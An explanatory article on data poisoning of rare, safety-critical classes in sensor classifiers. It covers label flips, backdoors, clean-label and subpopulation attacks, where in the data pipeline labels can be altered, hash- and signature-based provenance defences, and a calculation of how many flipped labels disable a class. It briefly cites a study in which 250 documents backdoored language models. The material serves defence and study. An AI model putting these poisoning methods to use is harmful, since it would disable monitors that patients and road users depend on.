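# Data poisoning of rare, safety-critical classes in sensor-based machine learning

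## Sensor classifiers, rare critical classes and data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. It threatens any system that learns from examples, but sensor classifiers may be especially exposed when they have to recognise something dangerous that seldom appears in their training data. These classifiers take their input from microphones, radar, radio receivers, motion sensors or medical monitors. For example, a traffic monitor may have to detect a truck on a road closed to heavy vehicles, and a bedside monitor may have to detect a heart rhythm that can kill within minutes. The truck and the heart rhythm each belong to a *rare critical class*, which is a class that makes up a small share of the data and whose misclassification can cause serious harm.

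A rare, safety-critical class has few training examples. Altering a handful of them may be enough to stop the model from recognizing the class, while overall accuracy barely changes because it depends mostly on the common classes. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Researchers have since studied poisoning at length in images, text and computer security, but much less in sensor signals.

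### From recording to decision

A microphone beside a city junction records continuously, but a classifier needs separate items, so developers first segment the recording, or cut it into pieces. Some use pieces of fixed length, as in Fraunhofer IDMT's *IDMT-TRAFFIC*, a traffic sound benchmark of 17,506 two-second stereo excerpts. Others cut the recording around events, such as a vehicle passing. *MELAUDIS* (Parineh, 2024) contains recordings of six types of vehicle in Melbourne, and *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) kept only the clips in which a single vehicle passes. This filter removes a difficulty found in comparable recordings from Montevideo, where, according to *Seeing Sound* (2022), several vehicles often pass at once, their sounds mix, and the annotations do not give the exact moment each one passes.

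Most sound classifiers then work on a converted form of the signal, usually a spectrogram, which is a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and loudness as brightness. Dahme resampled each clip to 16,000 samples a second, slid a 25-millisecond window along it in steps of 10 milliseconds, and reduced each window to the energy in 128 frequency bands between 20 and 8,000 hertz. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by dividing low frequencies more finely than high ones. A two-second clip becomes a grid of roughly 128 by 200 numbers.

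Radar developers often use a range-Doppler map instead. The radar sends out a series of short frequency sweeps. A Fourier transform along each sweep sorts the echoes by distance, and another across successive sweeps sorts them by speed towards or away from the sensor. A walking person appears as a small smear at one distance and a few neighbouring speeds. Electrocardiograms need less processing. Developers cut out a waveform window, a short stretch of the voltage trace covering one heartbeat or a few seconds of rhythm.

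Annotators then label the data. nuScenes is a public collection of driving data that the self-driving company Motional gathered in Boston and Singapore with cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). Annotators at Scale AI drew a three-dimensional box around each object and assigned it one of 23 classes. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the annotators labelled two frames per second and that an object keeps one class for as long as they track it. A scene lasts 20 seconds, so a malicious annotator could mislabel about 40 boxes with one choice of class.

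The developers then split the labelled records into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they keep out of training and use to measure how well the model works. Dahme put about 182 of his roughly 260 truck clips, or 70%, into the training set. Pieces of one recording should stay in the same set, because otherwise the test partly measures whether the model has memorized that recording. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training labels, which are its only information about what counts as a truck.

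The finished model gives each new clip a score for every class. The simplest rule picks the class with the highest score. Where one class matters more than the others, developers can instead have the system raise an alarm whenever that class's score passes a *decision threshold*. A lower threshold catches more true events but also causes more false alarms. For example, according to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), when the nuScenes team blurred faces and number plates in its images, it set the threshold so that the detector missed almost none of them, then discarded detections that did not overlap a known pedestrian or vehicle.

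### The quantities, in one small example

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 clips: 8,000 of cars, 1,800 of buses and 200 of trucks. The *class share* (β) is the fraction of a data set in a given class, here 2% for trucks. It can differ between the training set and the test set, so a value of β is of little use unless the data set is specified. The *imbalance ratio* (ρ) is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, here 8,000 / 200 = 40.

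Now an attacker changes the label of 50 trucks to "car" and leaves the sound alone. This is a *label flip*. The *poisoning rate*, altered records as a fraction of the whole training set, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The *within-class poisoned share* (f), altered records as a fraction of the targeted class's own training records, is 50 in 200, or 25%. Where every altered record comes from the targeted class, the two are tied together:

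f = poisoning rate / β (with β taken in the training set)

The same 0.5% is a quarter of a class with a 2% share, half of a class with a 1% share, and all of a class with a 0.5% share.

Dahme's experiment has almost these proportions. He relabelled 48 truck clips as cars and reported a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is their share of all 9,600 clips. If the 70% split held throughout, the training set had about 6,700 clips, and the poisoning rate in that set was about 0.7%. The within-class poisoned share is 48 of 182 truck clips, or 26%.

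Suppose a test set holds 2,500 clips, 50 of them trucks, and a model trained on clean data recognises 40 of the trucks. Its *recall* for trucks, the fraction of true members of the class that it recognises, is 80%. Medicine calls this measure sensitivity. If the poisoned model recognises 15 trucks and classifies 30 as cars and 5 as buses, recall drops to 30%. The *attack success rate*, the fraction of targeted test inputs that the poisoned model assigns to the class the attacker chose, is 60%, because 30 of the 50 trucks are classified as cars. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, because the model misclassifies 25 more of the 2,500 clips.

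*Provenance* is a checkable record of where a recording and its label came from and who has changed them. For each of the 50 flipped clips, it would list the microphone, the date, the annotator who first wrote "truck" and the account later used to change the label to "car". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For this monitor, the developers would have to argue that a truck recall of 80% is enough for the road in question and that the 200 labels used to calculate that figure are sound.

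### How rare, and why

The table gives real counts. The shares refer to each whole collection, before any split.

| Data set | Labelled items | Largest class | Critical class | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELAUDIS (sound) | ≈9,600 clips | car, ≈8,100 | truck, ≈260 | 2.7% |
| nuScenes (lidar, radar, cameras) | 1,166,187 boxes | car, 493,322 | child, 2,066 | 0.18% |
| nuScenes | as above | as above | ambulance, 49 | 0.004% |
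| MIT-BIH (electrocardiogram) | ≈110,000 annotations | normal beat, ≈75,000 | ventricular flutter, ≈470 | 0.4% |
| Train-horn collection (sound) | ≈17,400 clips | background noise, ≈6,300 | train horn, 5,289 | 30% |

The MELAUDIS counts deserve some caution because they are Dahme's own rounded figures and his preprint credits the data set to a different author than the repository record does. The nuScenes counts come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card (a standard summary sheet) based on the original paper. Scale AI gives the same numbers for cars and adult pedestrians.

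Dangerous classes are often rare in the data because they are rare where the sensors are placed. Cars make up 84% of the MELAUDIS clips because they make up most of the traffic, and a model that labeled every clip "car" would reach about 84% accuracy. Other dangerous events are hard to record. For example, researchers do not induce ventricular flutter, a very fast heart rhythm that can turn into cardiac arrest, just to collect data. In the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a long-used public collection of electrocardiograms, every flutter annotation comes from one patient's recording, so splitting the data by patient puts all the flutter examples in either the training set or the test set.

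Raw counts can overstate how much data there is on a rare class in driving datasets too. One ambulance that stayed in view for a full nuScenes scene would account for about 40 boxes, so the 49 ambulance boxes could come from as few as two vehicles. The sensors also capture less of a small object. The data card's totals average out to about 77 lidar points per car box and fewer than five per box around a child. Bad conditions reduce the data further. According to the nuScenes paper, the dataset's night scenes contain very few objects, and poorly visible ones are harder to annotate.

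How well a detector handles a rare class depends on more than the number of examples. nuScenes has nearly as many bicycle boxes (11,859) as motorcycle boxes (12,617), yet PointPillars, a lidar-based detector that the nuScenes team used as a baseline, had an average precision of 1.1 on bicycles and 27.4 on motorcycles. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both misses and false detections. Much of the gap seems to come from parked, half-hidden bicycles, since average precision on bicycles rose to 30 when the team counted only objects on roads and pavements.

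How rare a class is in a dataset can also have little to do with how dangerous it is to miss. Bicycle racks are about as rare in nuScenes as children, but failing to detect a rack does little harm. *End-to-End Train Horn Detection for Railway Transit Safety* describes a collection in which train horns, the critical sound, make up 30% of the clips, because its makers searched for them in online videos and added their own recordings. *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network-Based Event Detection in Tunnels Using Multiple Microphones* lists 200 car crashes and 200 tyre skids in the MIVIA road-audio collection. The crashes alone fill about 15% of its playing time, far more than they would on a real road. If all 17,400 clips of the train-horn collection went into training, a poisoning rate of 0.5% would cover 87 clips, equal to less than 2% of the horn clips. Searching for rare events therefore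 dilutes this kind of attack, at least for the classes the developers thought to search for. Fong and colleagues chose about three quarters of the images in the later nuImages collection partly for rare classes and bad weather.

### Rare groups inside common classes

Children can count as a rare class in nuScenes's original labels, which have a separate class for them, but not in its official detection task. For that task, the team merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten. They merged adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian" and dropped ambulances, wheelchairs and pushchairs.

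After the merger, children are a *subpopulation*, a group of similar inputs that need not match a labelled class. They make up 2,066 of the 220,194 pedestrian boxes, or 0.9%, and pedestrians make up 19% of all boxes. A detector could miss every child and lose less than one percentage point of recall on pedestrians. A report with one row per class would still list trucks but would not list children separately.

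In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that lie close together under some measure of distance, so it need not have a name. An attacker can find one by matching recorded features, where the data include such annotations, or by clustering inputs according to a neural network's internal representation of them. Clustering can reveal groups that no developer has thought to test.

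### Poisoning, honest error and evasion

Wrong labels are normal in sensor datasets. When the nuScenes team rendered its annotated scenes as videos, it found several objects that the annotators had missed, even after the annotation firm's repeated checks. A clip mislabelled "car" by mistake produces the same record as one mislabelled maliciously, and has the same effect on training.

Attacks usually differ from honest errors in their pattern. Random honest errors in 0.5% of the example's 10,000 clips would mislabel about one truck, while the attacker's 50 flips are all on trucks. Honest errors also cluster, because a truck and a bus can sound alike and an annotator may confuse them repeatedly. A cluster of wrong labels in one class is therefore a reason to check provenance records for who made the changes, but it does not prove an attack.

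In an *evasion* attack, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and alters the input at the time of use, for instance by muffling a truck so that a sound model classifies it as a car. This has to be repeated for every truck. An attacker who flips labels alters the training data once, before deployment, and the model then fails to recognise ordinary, unaltered trucks.

### What the attacker changes and what the victim sees

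*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning by whether the attacker alters the label, the input, or both. This is useful because what the attacker alters also determines what a person checking the records could notice.

A label-flipping attack puts false labels on genuine recordings and requires only write access to the annotation file. Anyone who plays an altered clip and reads its label can catch the mismatch, but a spot check may not include one. The finished system reports ordinary trucks as cars, which its operator can notice by comparing the reports with the actual traffic.

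A *backdoor* teaches the model to give a chosen answer when a particular pattern, the *trigger*, is present in the input. The attacker usually alters both the input and its label. Dahme stamped a bright square of 12 by 12 pixels into the corner of some truck spectrograms and relabelled them as cars. The square exists only in the spectrogram, so someone listening to the original audio would hear nothing odd. A model with a successful backdoor works normally on clean inputs, so it passes tests that lack the trigger and fails when the attacker presents it. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. For rare classes, a backdoor may have no more effect than relabelling alone. In Dahme's experiment the square made no difference, because the relabelling had already disabled the class.

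*Clean-label poisoning* leaves every label correct. The attacker changes the input slightly, for example by adding faint noise to car clips until the network's internal representation of them resembles that of one particular truck recording. After training on these clips as cars, the model classifies that truck recording as a car. A label audit does not reveal the attack, because the clips really are of cars. The method suits an attacker who can supply recordings but does not control the labelling. However, NIST reports that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples.

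A *subpopulation attack* is meant to make a model fail on one group while leaving the rest of its behaviour intact. Suppose 40 of the 1,800 buses in the example are electric. The attacker adds recordings of electric buses labelled "car", and the model starts to miss electric buses while its recall on buses as a whole stays nearly level. Jagielski and colleagues model an attacker who can only add records and cannot see the victim's data set, but has a separate one drawn from the same source. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adding 126 points was enough to produce a 74% error rate on one subpopulation. The failure needs no trigger beyond the presence of a person or vehicle from the group.

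These types overlap. A subpopulation attack often consists of label flips, and Zhao and colleagues describe a method, FLIP, that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. NIST also classifies attacks by aim, and disabling a rare class falls between two of its categories. It is wider than targeted poisoning, which NIST defines as changing predictions on a small number of chosen samples, and far narrower than availability poisoning, which degrades the whole model. NIST considers availability attacks usually detectable from standard performance metrics because they cause such a large drop, whereas the 50 flips in the example lowered accuracy by one point.

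## Where recordings and labels can be altered before training

The attacker in the truck example changed 50 labels out of 10,000. How hard that is depends on who can write to the files, and many people and companies may handle sensor data between the microphone and the finished model. Dahme assumes that an attacker, such as a malicious employee, a compromised annotation firm or a supplier, can write to at least one stage whose output nobody signs. He rates how exposed each stage is using his own judgement, and did not test the stages individually.

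### The pipeline, stage by stage

The sensor is probably the hardest place to attack one rare class. Maintenance staff, the firmware's maker and any passer-by can reach a street microphone, and they could play false sounds to it, turn it away from the road or set its clock wrong. But to target truck recordings, they would have to act whenever a truck passed. Checks on the stored file will not reveal this tampering, because the file is an accurate copy of what the microphone picked up. A camera on the same road might reveal it by showing trucks that are missing from the sound data.

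Medical sensors give attackers more points of entry because they connect to phones, hospital networks and other manufacturers' equipment. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) report that 11 of the 15 devices they analysed were vulnerable to false data from connected equipment, such as portable electrocardiogram monitors. They focused on false readings during use, which they consider the easiest attack to carry out. If a manufacturer later retrains its model on readings from the field, the same false data could end up in the training set.

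Whoever runs the storage can alter the recordings in it. In a hospital, recordings are often stored on the PACS, a server that holds scans and passes them between departments. Someone with write access could delete truck clips, mix in a trigger sound, or add the faint noise that a clean-label attack needs. Dahme rates raw files as a high risk for backdoors and a low risk for label flips, since the files contain no labels. Developers can detect an altered file by comparing its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the hash they took when the recording arrived. To notice a deleted file, they also need a list of the expected files.

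The annotation table is the obvious place to flip labels. Annotators, their supervisors, the annotation firm's administrators and the developers may all be able to edit it, and changing 50 labels in a spreadsheet takes little time. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists outsourced labelling firms and insiders who mislabel on purpose among the main entry points. An edit history shows which labels were changed after delivery, but catching a label that was false from the start requires a second person to check the recording.

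During feature generation, a program turns each clip into a spectrogram and writes a *manifest*, an index that pairs each clip with its spectrogram and label. Developers, or anyone who gets into their code repository, could change the program to add a trigger to the spectrograms of chosen trucks. An altered manifest could also flip labels while the annotation table stays correct. Hershkovitz warns that changes at this stage can survive later validation because standardising and compressing the data tends to hide their traces. Developers can check for changes by running a reviewed copy of the program on the original recordings and comparing the results.

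The split into training and test sets is usually another small file that the developers control. An attacker could edit it to move truck clips out of the training set, but altering the test labels as well would do more to hide the attack. In the earlier example, the poisoned model classified 30 of the 50 test trucks as cars. If the attacker also relabelled those 30 clips as cars, the test set would contain 20 trucks, of which the model recognises 15. Measured recall would then be 75%, close to the clean model's 80%, although true recall is 30%. One safeguard is to have someone outside the development team hold the test set and its labels.

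An attacker who can overwrite the stored model does not need to touch the data, because they can replace the model with one they trained themselves. A hash of the model file, taken when training ends, exposes the swap, but it does not help if the developers started from a model that was already poisoned. In a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, 48.1% said they continue training third-party models on their own data (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*).

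### Why sensor records are hard to check

A reviewer can scan a page of photo thumbnails labelled "car" and spot the truck. But few people can tell a truck from a bus in a spectrogram, so the reviewer has to play each clip. Range-Doppler maps are even harder to check because they have no sound to play.

Sensor labels often come from an expert, such as a cardiologist, or from a second sensor, such as a camera mounted beside the radar. The second sensor makes the labels easier to check, but it also gives attackers another target. Developers match the two recordings by time, so an attacker who shifts one clock by a few seconds could attach a truck's label to the car behind it, even though both recordings are genuine.

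Rare examples also tend to come from few sources. An attacker could affect every example of ventricular flutter in the MIT-BIH database by altering one patient's file. When several hospitals or cities pool their data, one of them may supply most of the examples of a rare event, and the others may have nothing to compare them with.

Developers who cannot record enough rare events may buy data or collect it online. Hershkovitz counts data brokers among the entry points, and a buyer usually has no record of what happened to the data before delivery. Online collections can change after their makers check them. *SAGE* (2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two very large image collections that store web addresses instead of pictures. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images by buying expired domains on those lists. Anyone who collects data online,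 as the makers of the train-horn collection did, can guard against later swaps by keeping their own copies, or at least a hash of each file, but neither shows that a clip was genuine when they downloaded it.

### Generated recordings

Developers can also generate the missing examples. A *diffusion model* learns to turn random noise into realistic data, and with a few real recordings of an activity it can produce many artificial ones. Developers add these to the classifier's training set, so an attacker can poison the classifier without altering its real recordings.

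Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026), in *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, tested a backdoor attack on activity classifiers that use body-worn motion sensors. In their threat model, developers have only a few real examples of an activity, so they generate more with a diffusion model guided by text descriptions. The attacker controls part of the diffusion model's training data or can change the descriptions. For example, they might pair a recording of walking with the text "An old man is running". Training the classifier on the resulting synthetic data plants the backdoor.

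The experiments used three public data sets: Skoda (car assembly workers), Opportunity (everyday activities) and a set of hand gestures. Backdoored samples made up 10% of the data. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores on clean data with ten real examples per activity. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of a model's detections that are correct.

| Data set | F1 before the attack | F1 after the attack |
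|---|---|---|
| Skoda | 0.986 | 0.961 |
| Opportunity | 0.933 | 0.873 |
| Hand gestures | 0.949 | 0.901 |

On the Skoda data set, the average attack success rate rose from 60% with five real examples per activity to 90% with twenty, and the other two data sets showed the same trend. Collecting more examples did not protect against the attack, at least while the poisoned share stayed at 10%.

This is some evidence that poison can pass through a generator into a sensor classifier, but we can infer little from it about rare critical classes. Each data set covers only one to four people, none of the activities is a dangerous event such as a fall, and the 10% poisoning rate is much higher than the 0.5% in the truck example. A developer who knew the clean score on Opportunity would also notice the six-point drop, although one who had only ever used the poisoned generator would have no clean score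 for comparison.

Provenance records need different entries for generated data, which was not recorded by a microphone at a particular place and time. They should at least mark the data as synthetic and identify the generator's version, its training data and the text prompt used.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and signed manifests

Provenance records are only useful if an attacker cannot rewrite them without being detected. Dahme proposes to protect them with SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any file into a 64-character code. The same content always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same code.

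A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes of many records into one. For each record, Dahme hashes together its identifier, its label, the hash of the sound file and the hash of the spectrogram to produce a leaf. A program then hashes the leaves in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains.

Suppose a data set has ten records, and record 7 is a truck. The program pairs records 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, then joins the pairs into groups of four, and the first two groups into a group of eight. The pair of records 9 and 10 joins the group of eight in the last step. Someone then changes the label of record 7 to "car". The table shows which hashes change, using invented hashes cut to four characters.

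| Hash covering | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Record 7 | 9c41 | e07b |
| Records 7–8 | 5d2e | 18fa |
| Records 5–8 | b360 | 72c9 |
| Records 1–8 | 04ad | d6e5 |
| Records 1–10 (root) | 7f18 | 3ab2 |

Every other hash in the tree stays the same. A developer with both versions of the tree can start at the root and follow the changed hashes down to record 7. Someone with only the original root can check record 7 using four other hashes: those for record 8, records 5–6, records 1–4 and records 9–10. For the 9,600 clips in Dahme's experiment, this check would take at most 14 hashes.

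The attacker could recalculate the whole tree after changing the label, so the developers also sign the root with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but the attacker would need the secret key to sign a new root. Before training starts, the training program recalculates the root from the data and stops if it does not match the signed one. The developers can also publish the root in a log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones, so that even someone with the secret key cannot replace the root unnoticed. Dahme recommends a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, because the records may have to stay trustworthy for ten years or more.

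A hash can expose a flipped label only if it covers the label, as the leaves of Dahme's hash tree do. Dahme also lists hashes of the spectrogram files as a control that exposes label flips, but this looks like a mistake, because flipping a label doesn't change the spectrogram.

A signature shows that a record has not changed since it was signed, but not that its label is true. If an annotator hears a truck and writes "car", the signed record will preserve the false label and pass every later signature check. Dahme calls cryptographic controls the only reliable defences against his attacks, but one of his attackers is a compromised annotation firm, which could sign its own false labels. Signing each label when the annotator enters it shortens the period in which someone else can alter it and shows whose account it came from. Finding labels that were false from the start requires a second annotator,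 a second sensor or statistical checks on the data.

Legitimate corrections also change the root, so a team that fixes a label has to sign a new version and record who made the change and why. Otherwise people will get used to mismatches and start to ignore them.

### How realistic the threat is

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of respondents said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. The researchers also argue that academic work assumes too powerful an attacker. Most of the poisoning studies they compared altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and few respondents had a data set in which an outsider could change that much.

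This second criticism is weaker for rare classes, where altering 0.5% of the data may be enough. The access figures also cover only third parties, not employees or contractors who already work on the labels and don't need to break in. Even among respondents whose training data was closed to third parties, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of someone poisoning a deployed sensor classifier, and the known cases involve other kinds of system. Nisos, a security company, cites attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a case at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, in which someone used a code-altering tool to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware. Some of the variants could not run but still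 counted as members of the same family. Hershkovitz, who writes that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical, gives four main cases, none of which involves a deployed sensor classifier. Three concern a chatbot, web data and online propaganda, and the fourth is a research study on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that sensor systems are safe. In *Data poisoning*, Vectra AI reports that it found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any source it checked. The public record of attacks on AI in general is also thin. According to Trend Micro, MITRE ATLAS, a well-known catalogue of such attacks, accepted only 31 case studies between 2020 and 2025. Some incidents may never become public, because MITRE also runs a scheme in which trusted members share protected and anonymised reports (MITRE, 2024). Victims may also mistake a flipped label for an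 honest error.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026) gives the most detailed threat analysis for medicine. It considers an insider with ordinary access, such as a radiology technician or research coordinator, who can add or change data but cannot touch the model's code or the training system. The paper reviews 41 earlier studies and presents eight hypothetical scenarios. In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a hospital's archive, causing a pneumonia detector trained on a million images to miss the disease in certain groups of patients.

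Their main finding is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system, usually with a success rate of at least 60%, and that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. These findings come from their analysis of the earlier studies, not a new experiment. For the type of neural network common in medical imaging, the results they summarise come mainly from standard collections of ordinary photographs, with some medical images. The success rates count only inputs that contain a trigger, so they measure how well backdoors work, not the loss of a whole class.

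The clearest support for the claim that the size of the data set does not matter comes from work on language models. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor regardless of the model's size. Abtahi and colleagues explain the effect by repetition, since a model that goes through its data three to five times processes 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times. But it also processes each clean sample three to five times, so repetition alone does not explain why the number of clean samples would make no difference.

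Abtahi and colleagues have stated the finding with varying caution. The abstract of their preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), says that 100 to 500 samples suffice "regardless of dataset size". *Veneno digital*, a newspaper article by Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues (2026), says that 100 to 500 altered images in a database of millions would be enough, but not that the evidence came mostly from other fields. Karolinska Institutet's interview with Abtahi, *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), more cautiously limits the figure to "some settings" and stresses that the paper does not claim health care is under attack. The estimate that detecting an attack would take 6 to 12 months is expert judgement.

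One of their calculations is useful for rare classes, even if the headline figure is not. In it, one of 50 hospitals contributes 250 poisoned records to a shared collection of a million, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. If all 250 came from a class that makes up 0.1% of the collection, they would be a quarter of that class. A single hospital could therefore do to a rare class in a large collection roughly what the attacker did to the trucks.

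A developer might check a small critical class by hand, which is a good defence against an attacker who adds clips falsely labelled as trucks, but does not work against label flips that remove real ones. A team that depends on 200 truck clips can listen to all of them in an afternoon, and would surely notice if a quarter were wrong. But if an attacker flips the labels on 50 of those clips, they are no longer in the truck class. The team would listen to the remaining 150, find a truck in each one and conclude that the labels were sound.

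The missing trucks are now among 8,050 clips labelled "car". If the team played 100 of those at random, it would have a 46% chance of hearing at least one truck, and it might well dismiss a single truck as an honest mistake. It would have to play about 470 for a 95% chance. If the person who first collected the trucks kept a separate list of their 200 identifiers, comparing it with the training manifest would show at once which 50 labels had changed.

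## Why a few altered labels can disable a rare class

Whether 50 flipped labels can stop a model from recognising trucks depends partly on how clearly trucks differ from cars in the clean data. An ideal classifier is the easiest case to work out. It has unlimited data and always assigns a new clip the most common label among similar clips.

### How many flips it takes

Without the buses, the training set in the truck example holds 8,000 car clips and 200 truck clips. Suppose 90 of these clips sound much like a new clip, and 60 of the 90 are trucks. The odds in favour of "truck" are 2 to 1, so the classifier answers "truck". An attacker then relabels a random quarter of all truck clips as cars. This changes about 15 of the 60 similar truck clips, which ties the count at 45 to 45. One more flip among them changes the answer to "car".

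The same calculation works for any odds. Let L be the clean odds in favour of the rare class at a given input, meaning that there are L similar records of the rare class for every one of the common class. If the attacker flips a share f of the rare class, the rare side keeps L(1 − f) records and the common side grows to 1 + fL. The answer changes when the common side becomes larger, which happens when

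f > ½(1 − 1/L)

The ½ appears because each flip takes a record from one side and adds it to the other. The table gives the threshold for several values of L.

| Clean odds for "truck" (L) | Share of trucks to flip | Flips out of 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8% | 17 |
| 2 | 25% | 50 |
| 5 | 40% | 80 |
| 20 | 47.5% | 95 |
| very large | 50% | 100 |

An ideal classifier therefore misses the ambiguous trucks first. The attacker has to flip just over half of the truck labels to make it miss the trucks that sound like nothing else. In the running example, flipping 25% of the truck labels cut recall from 80% to 30%. An ideal classifier would lose that much recall only if half of all trucks had odds between 1 and 2. In Dahme's experiment, flipping 26% of the truck labels disabled the class, so either nearly all his truck clips had odds below about 2.1 or his network was more sensitive to flipped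 labels than an ideal classifier.

Rarity helps the attacker because a rare class has fewer labels to flip, and because its lower odds mean that a smaller fraction of them must be flipped. Suppose a certain engine noise is 80 times as common among trucks as among cars. If the training set held 8,000 truck clips and 8,000 car clips, the odds that a clip with that noise came from a truck would be 80 to 1, and the attacker would have to flip the labels on 49.4% of the truck clips, or about 3,950. With only 200 truck clips and still 8,000 car clips, the odds drop to 2 to 1 and the attacker needs to flip 50, a 79-fold reduction. Having fewer truck clips accounts for a factor of 40, and the lower odds account for a factor of about two.

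If trucks were rarer still, with 100 cars to every truck, the odds of a truck at this noise level would be 0.8. The clean model would already output "car", so the attacker would not need to alter any labels.

### What class weights change

When some classes are rare, developers often weight each record by the inverse of its class's size, so that all classes count equally in training. In the example, each truck clip would count as much as 40 car clips. Oversampling, which repeats each truck clip 40 times, has much the same effect.

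For an ideal classifier, these weights make random flips from "truck" to "car" almost harmless. With equal class weights, the classifier answers "truck" whenever a sound is more common among trucks than among cars. After 50 flips, the clips labelled "truck" are still all trucks, and the weights make up for their smaller number. The clips labelled "car" now include 50 trucks, but these are only 0.6% of 8,050. Let K be how many times as common a sound is among trucks as among cars. The classifier now answers "truck" when

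K > 0.994 + 0.006K

which is true exactly when K is greater than 1, as before the attack. The attacker could flip 199 of the 200 trucks without changing this condition. The model does become less confident. At K = 80, the weighted odds for "truck" fall from 80 to about 54, which matters only if the system needs a very high score to raise an alarm.

Lowering the decision threshold gives similar protection. An ideal classifier assigns a truck probability of 67% to the ambiguous clip with 2 to 1 odds, and flipping the labels of a share f of the trucks multiplies that probability by 1 − f. If the system raises an alarm at 10% instead of 50%, the attacker has to flip 85% of the truck labels to prevent an alarm on that clip.

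The weighting result depends on having many examples of every kind of truck, which a rare class lacks. At the opposite extreme is a model that copies the label of the single most similar training clip. If a quarter of the truck labels are wrong, this model will label about a quarter of new trucks as cars. Weighting cannot help because the model uses only one clip for each prediction. Large neural networks can memorise individual records and may behave partly like this, especially where examples are sparse.

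Weights also reduce the number of labels an attacker must change to get cars classified as trucks. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 similar clips of diesel cars, none of which sound like a truck. Without weights, the attacker would have to relabel 501 of them as trucks for an ideal classifier to make this error. With inverse-frequency weights, 28 would be enough, because each false truck clip counts as much as about 35 car clips. This would cause many false alarms, and an operator who responds by raising the decision threshold will miss real trucks. However, anyone checking the truck class by hand would find these 28 clips.

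These calculations do not show how a trained network would behave. To rely on class weights as a defence, a developer would have to flip labels in the actual training set and measure truck recall with and without the weights.

### Aiming at one group

The attacker can choose which trucks to relabel. Suppose 20 of the 200 trucks are refuse trucks, which sound unlike anything else in the data. Without class weights, flipping 11 of their labels to "car", a poisoning rate of about 0.1%, is enough to make an ideal classifier predict "car" for every refuse truck. With inverse-frequency weights, the attacker would need to flip all 20, because one correctly labelled refuse truck would outweigh the 19 mislabelled ones.

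Jagielski and colleagues prove a general version of the unweighted result. They assume that the data consist of k separate groups, that there are two possible labels, and that the learner knows which group each input belongs to. They also assume that the learner, using only a group's own training labels, gives the whole group whichever label makes fewer mistakes on them. They call such a learner locally dependent.

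Under these assumptions, an attacker can defeat any learner by adding at most n/k records to a training set of n records in k groups. The smallest group has at most n/k records, so the attacker can copy each one and give the copy the opposite label. The learner then has equal evidence for both labels and cannot tell which are genuine. This only produces a tie, so the attacker may need one more record to break it. An attacker who flips existing labels instead of adding records needs about half as many changes, which is the 50% limit from the table above.

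The theorem also covers the case where the smallest group makes up a known share α of the underlying population. Fewer than 2αn added records are then enough, with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−αn/2). A sample will usually contain about αn records from the group, and the factor of two allows for samples that contain more. The stated probability looks slightly too high, because the standard version of the bound used in the proof gives 1 − exp(−αn/3). In the paper's own example, a 1% group in a set of 1,000 records, this lowers the guarantee from 99.3% to 96.4%, but it makes little difference to the size of the attack.

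They tested how far real networks follow the theorem by clustering CIFAR-10 photographs into 100 groups and attacking one group at a time by adding mislabelled images. The table shows the results for VGG-16, a large image network that they had first trained on another collection.

| Wrong images added per correct image in the group | Share of the group's labels that are wrong | Rise in error, worst group | Rise in error, average of five worst groups |
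|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 43 points | 29 points |
| 1 | 50% | 74 points | 62 points |
| 2 | 67% | 74 points | 63 points |

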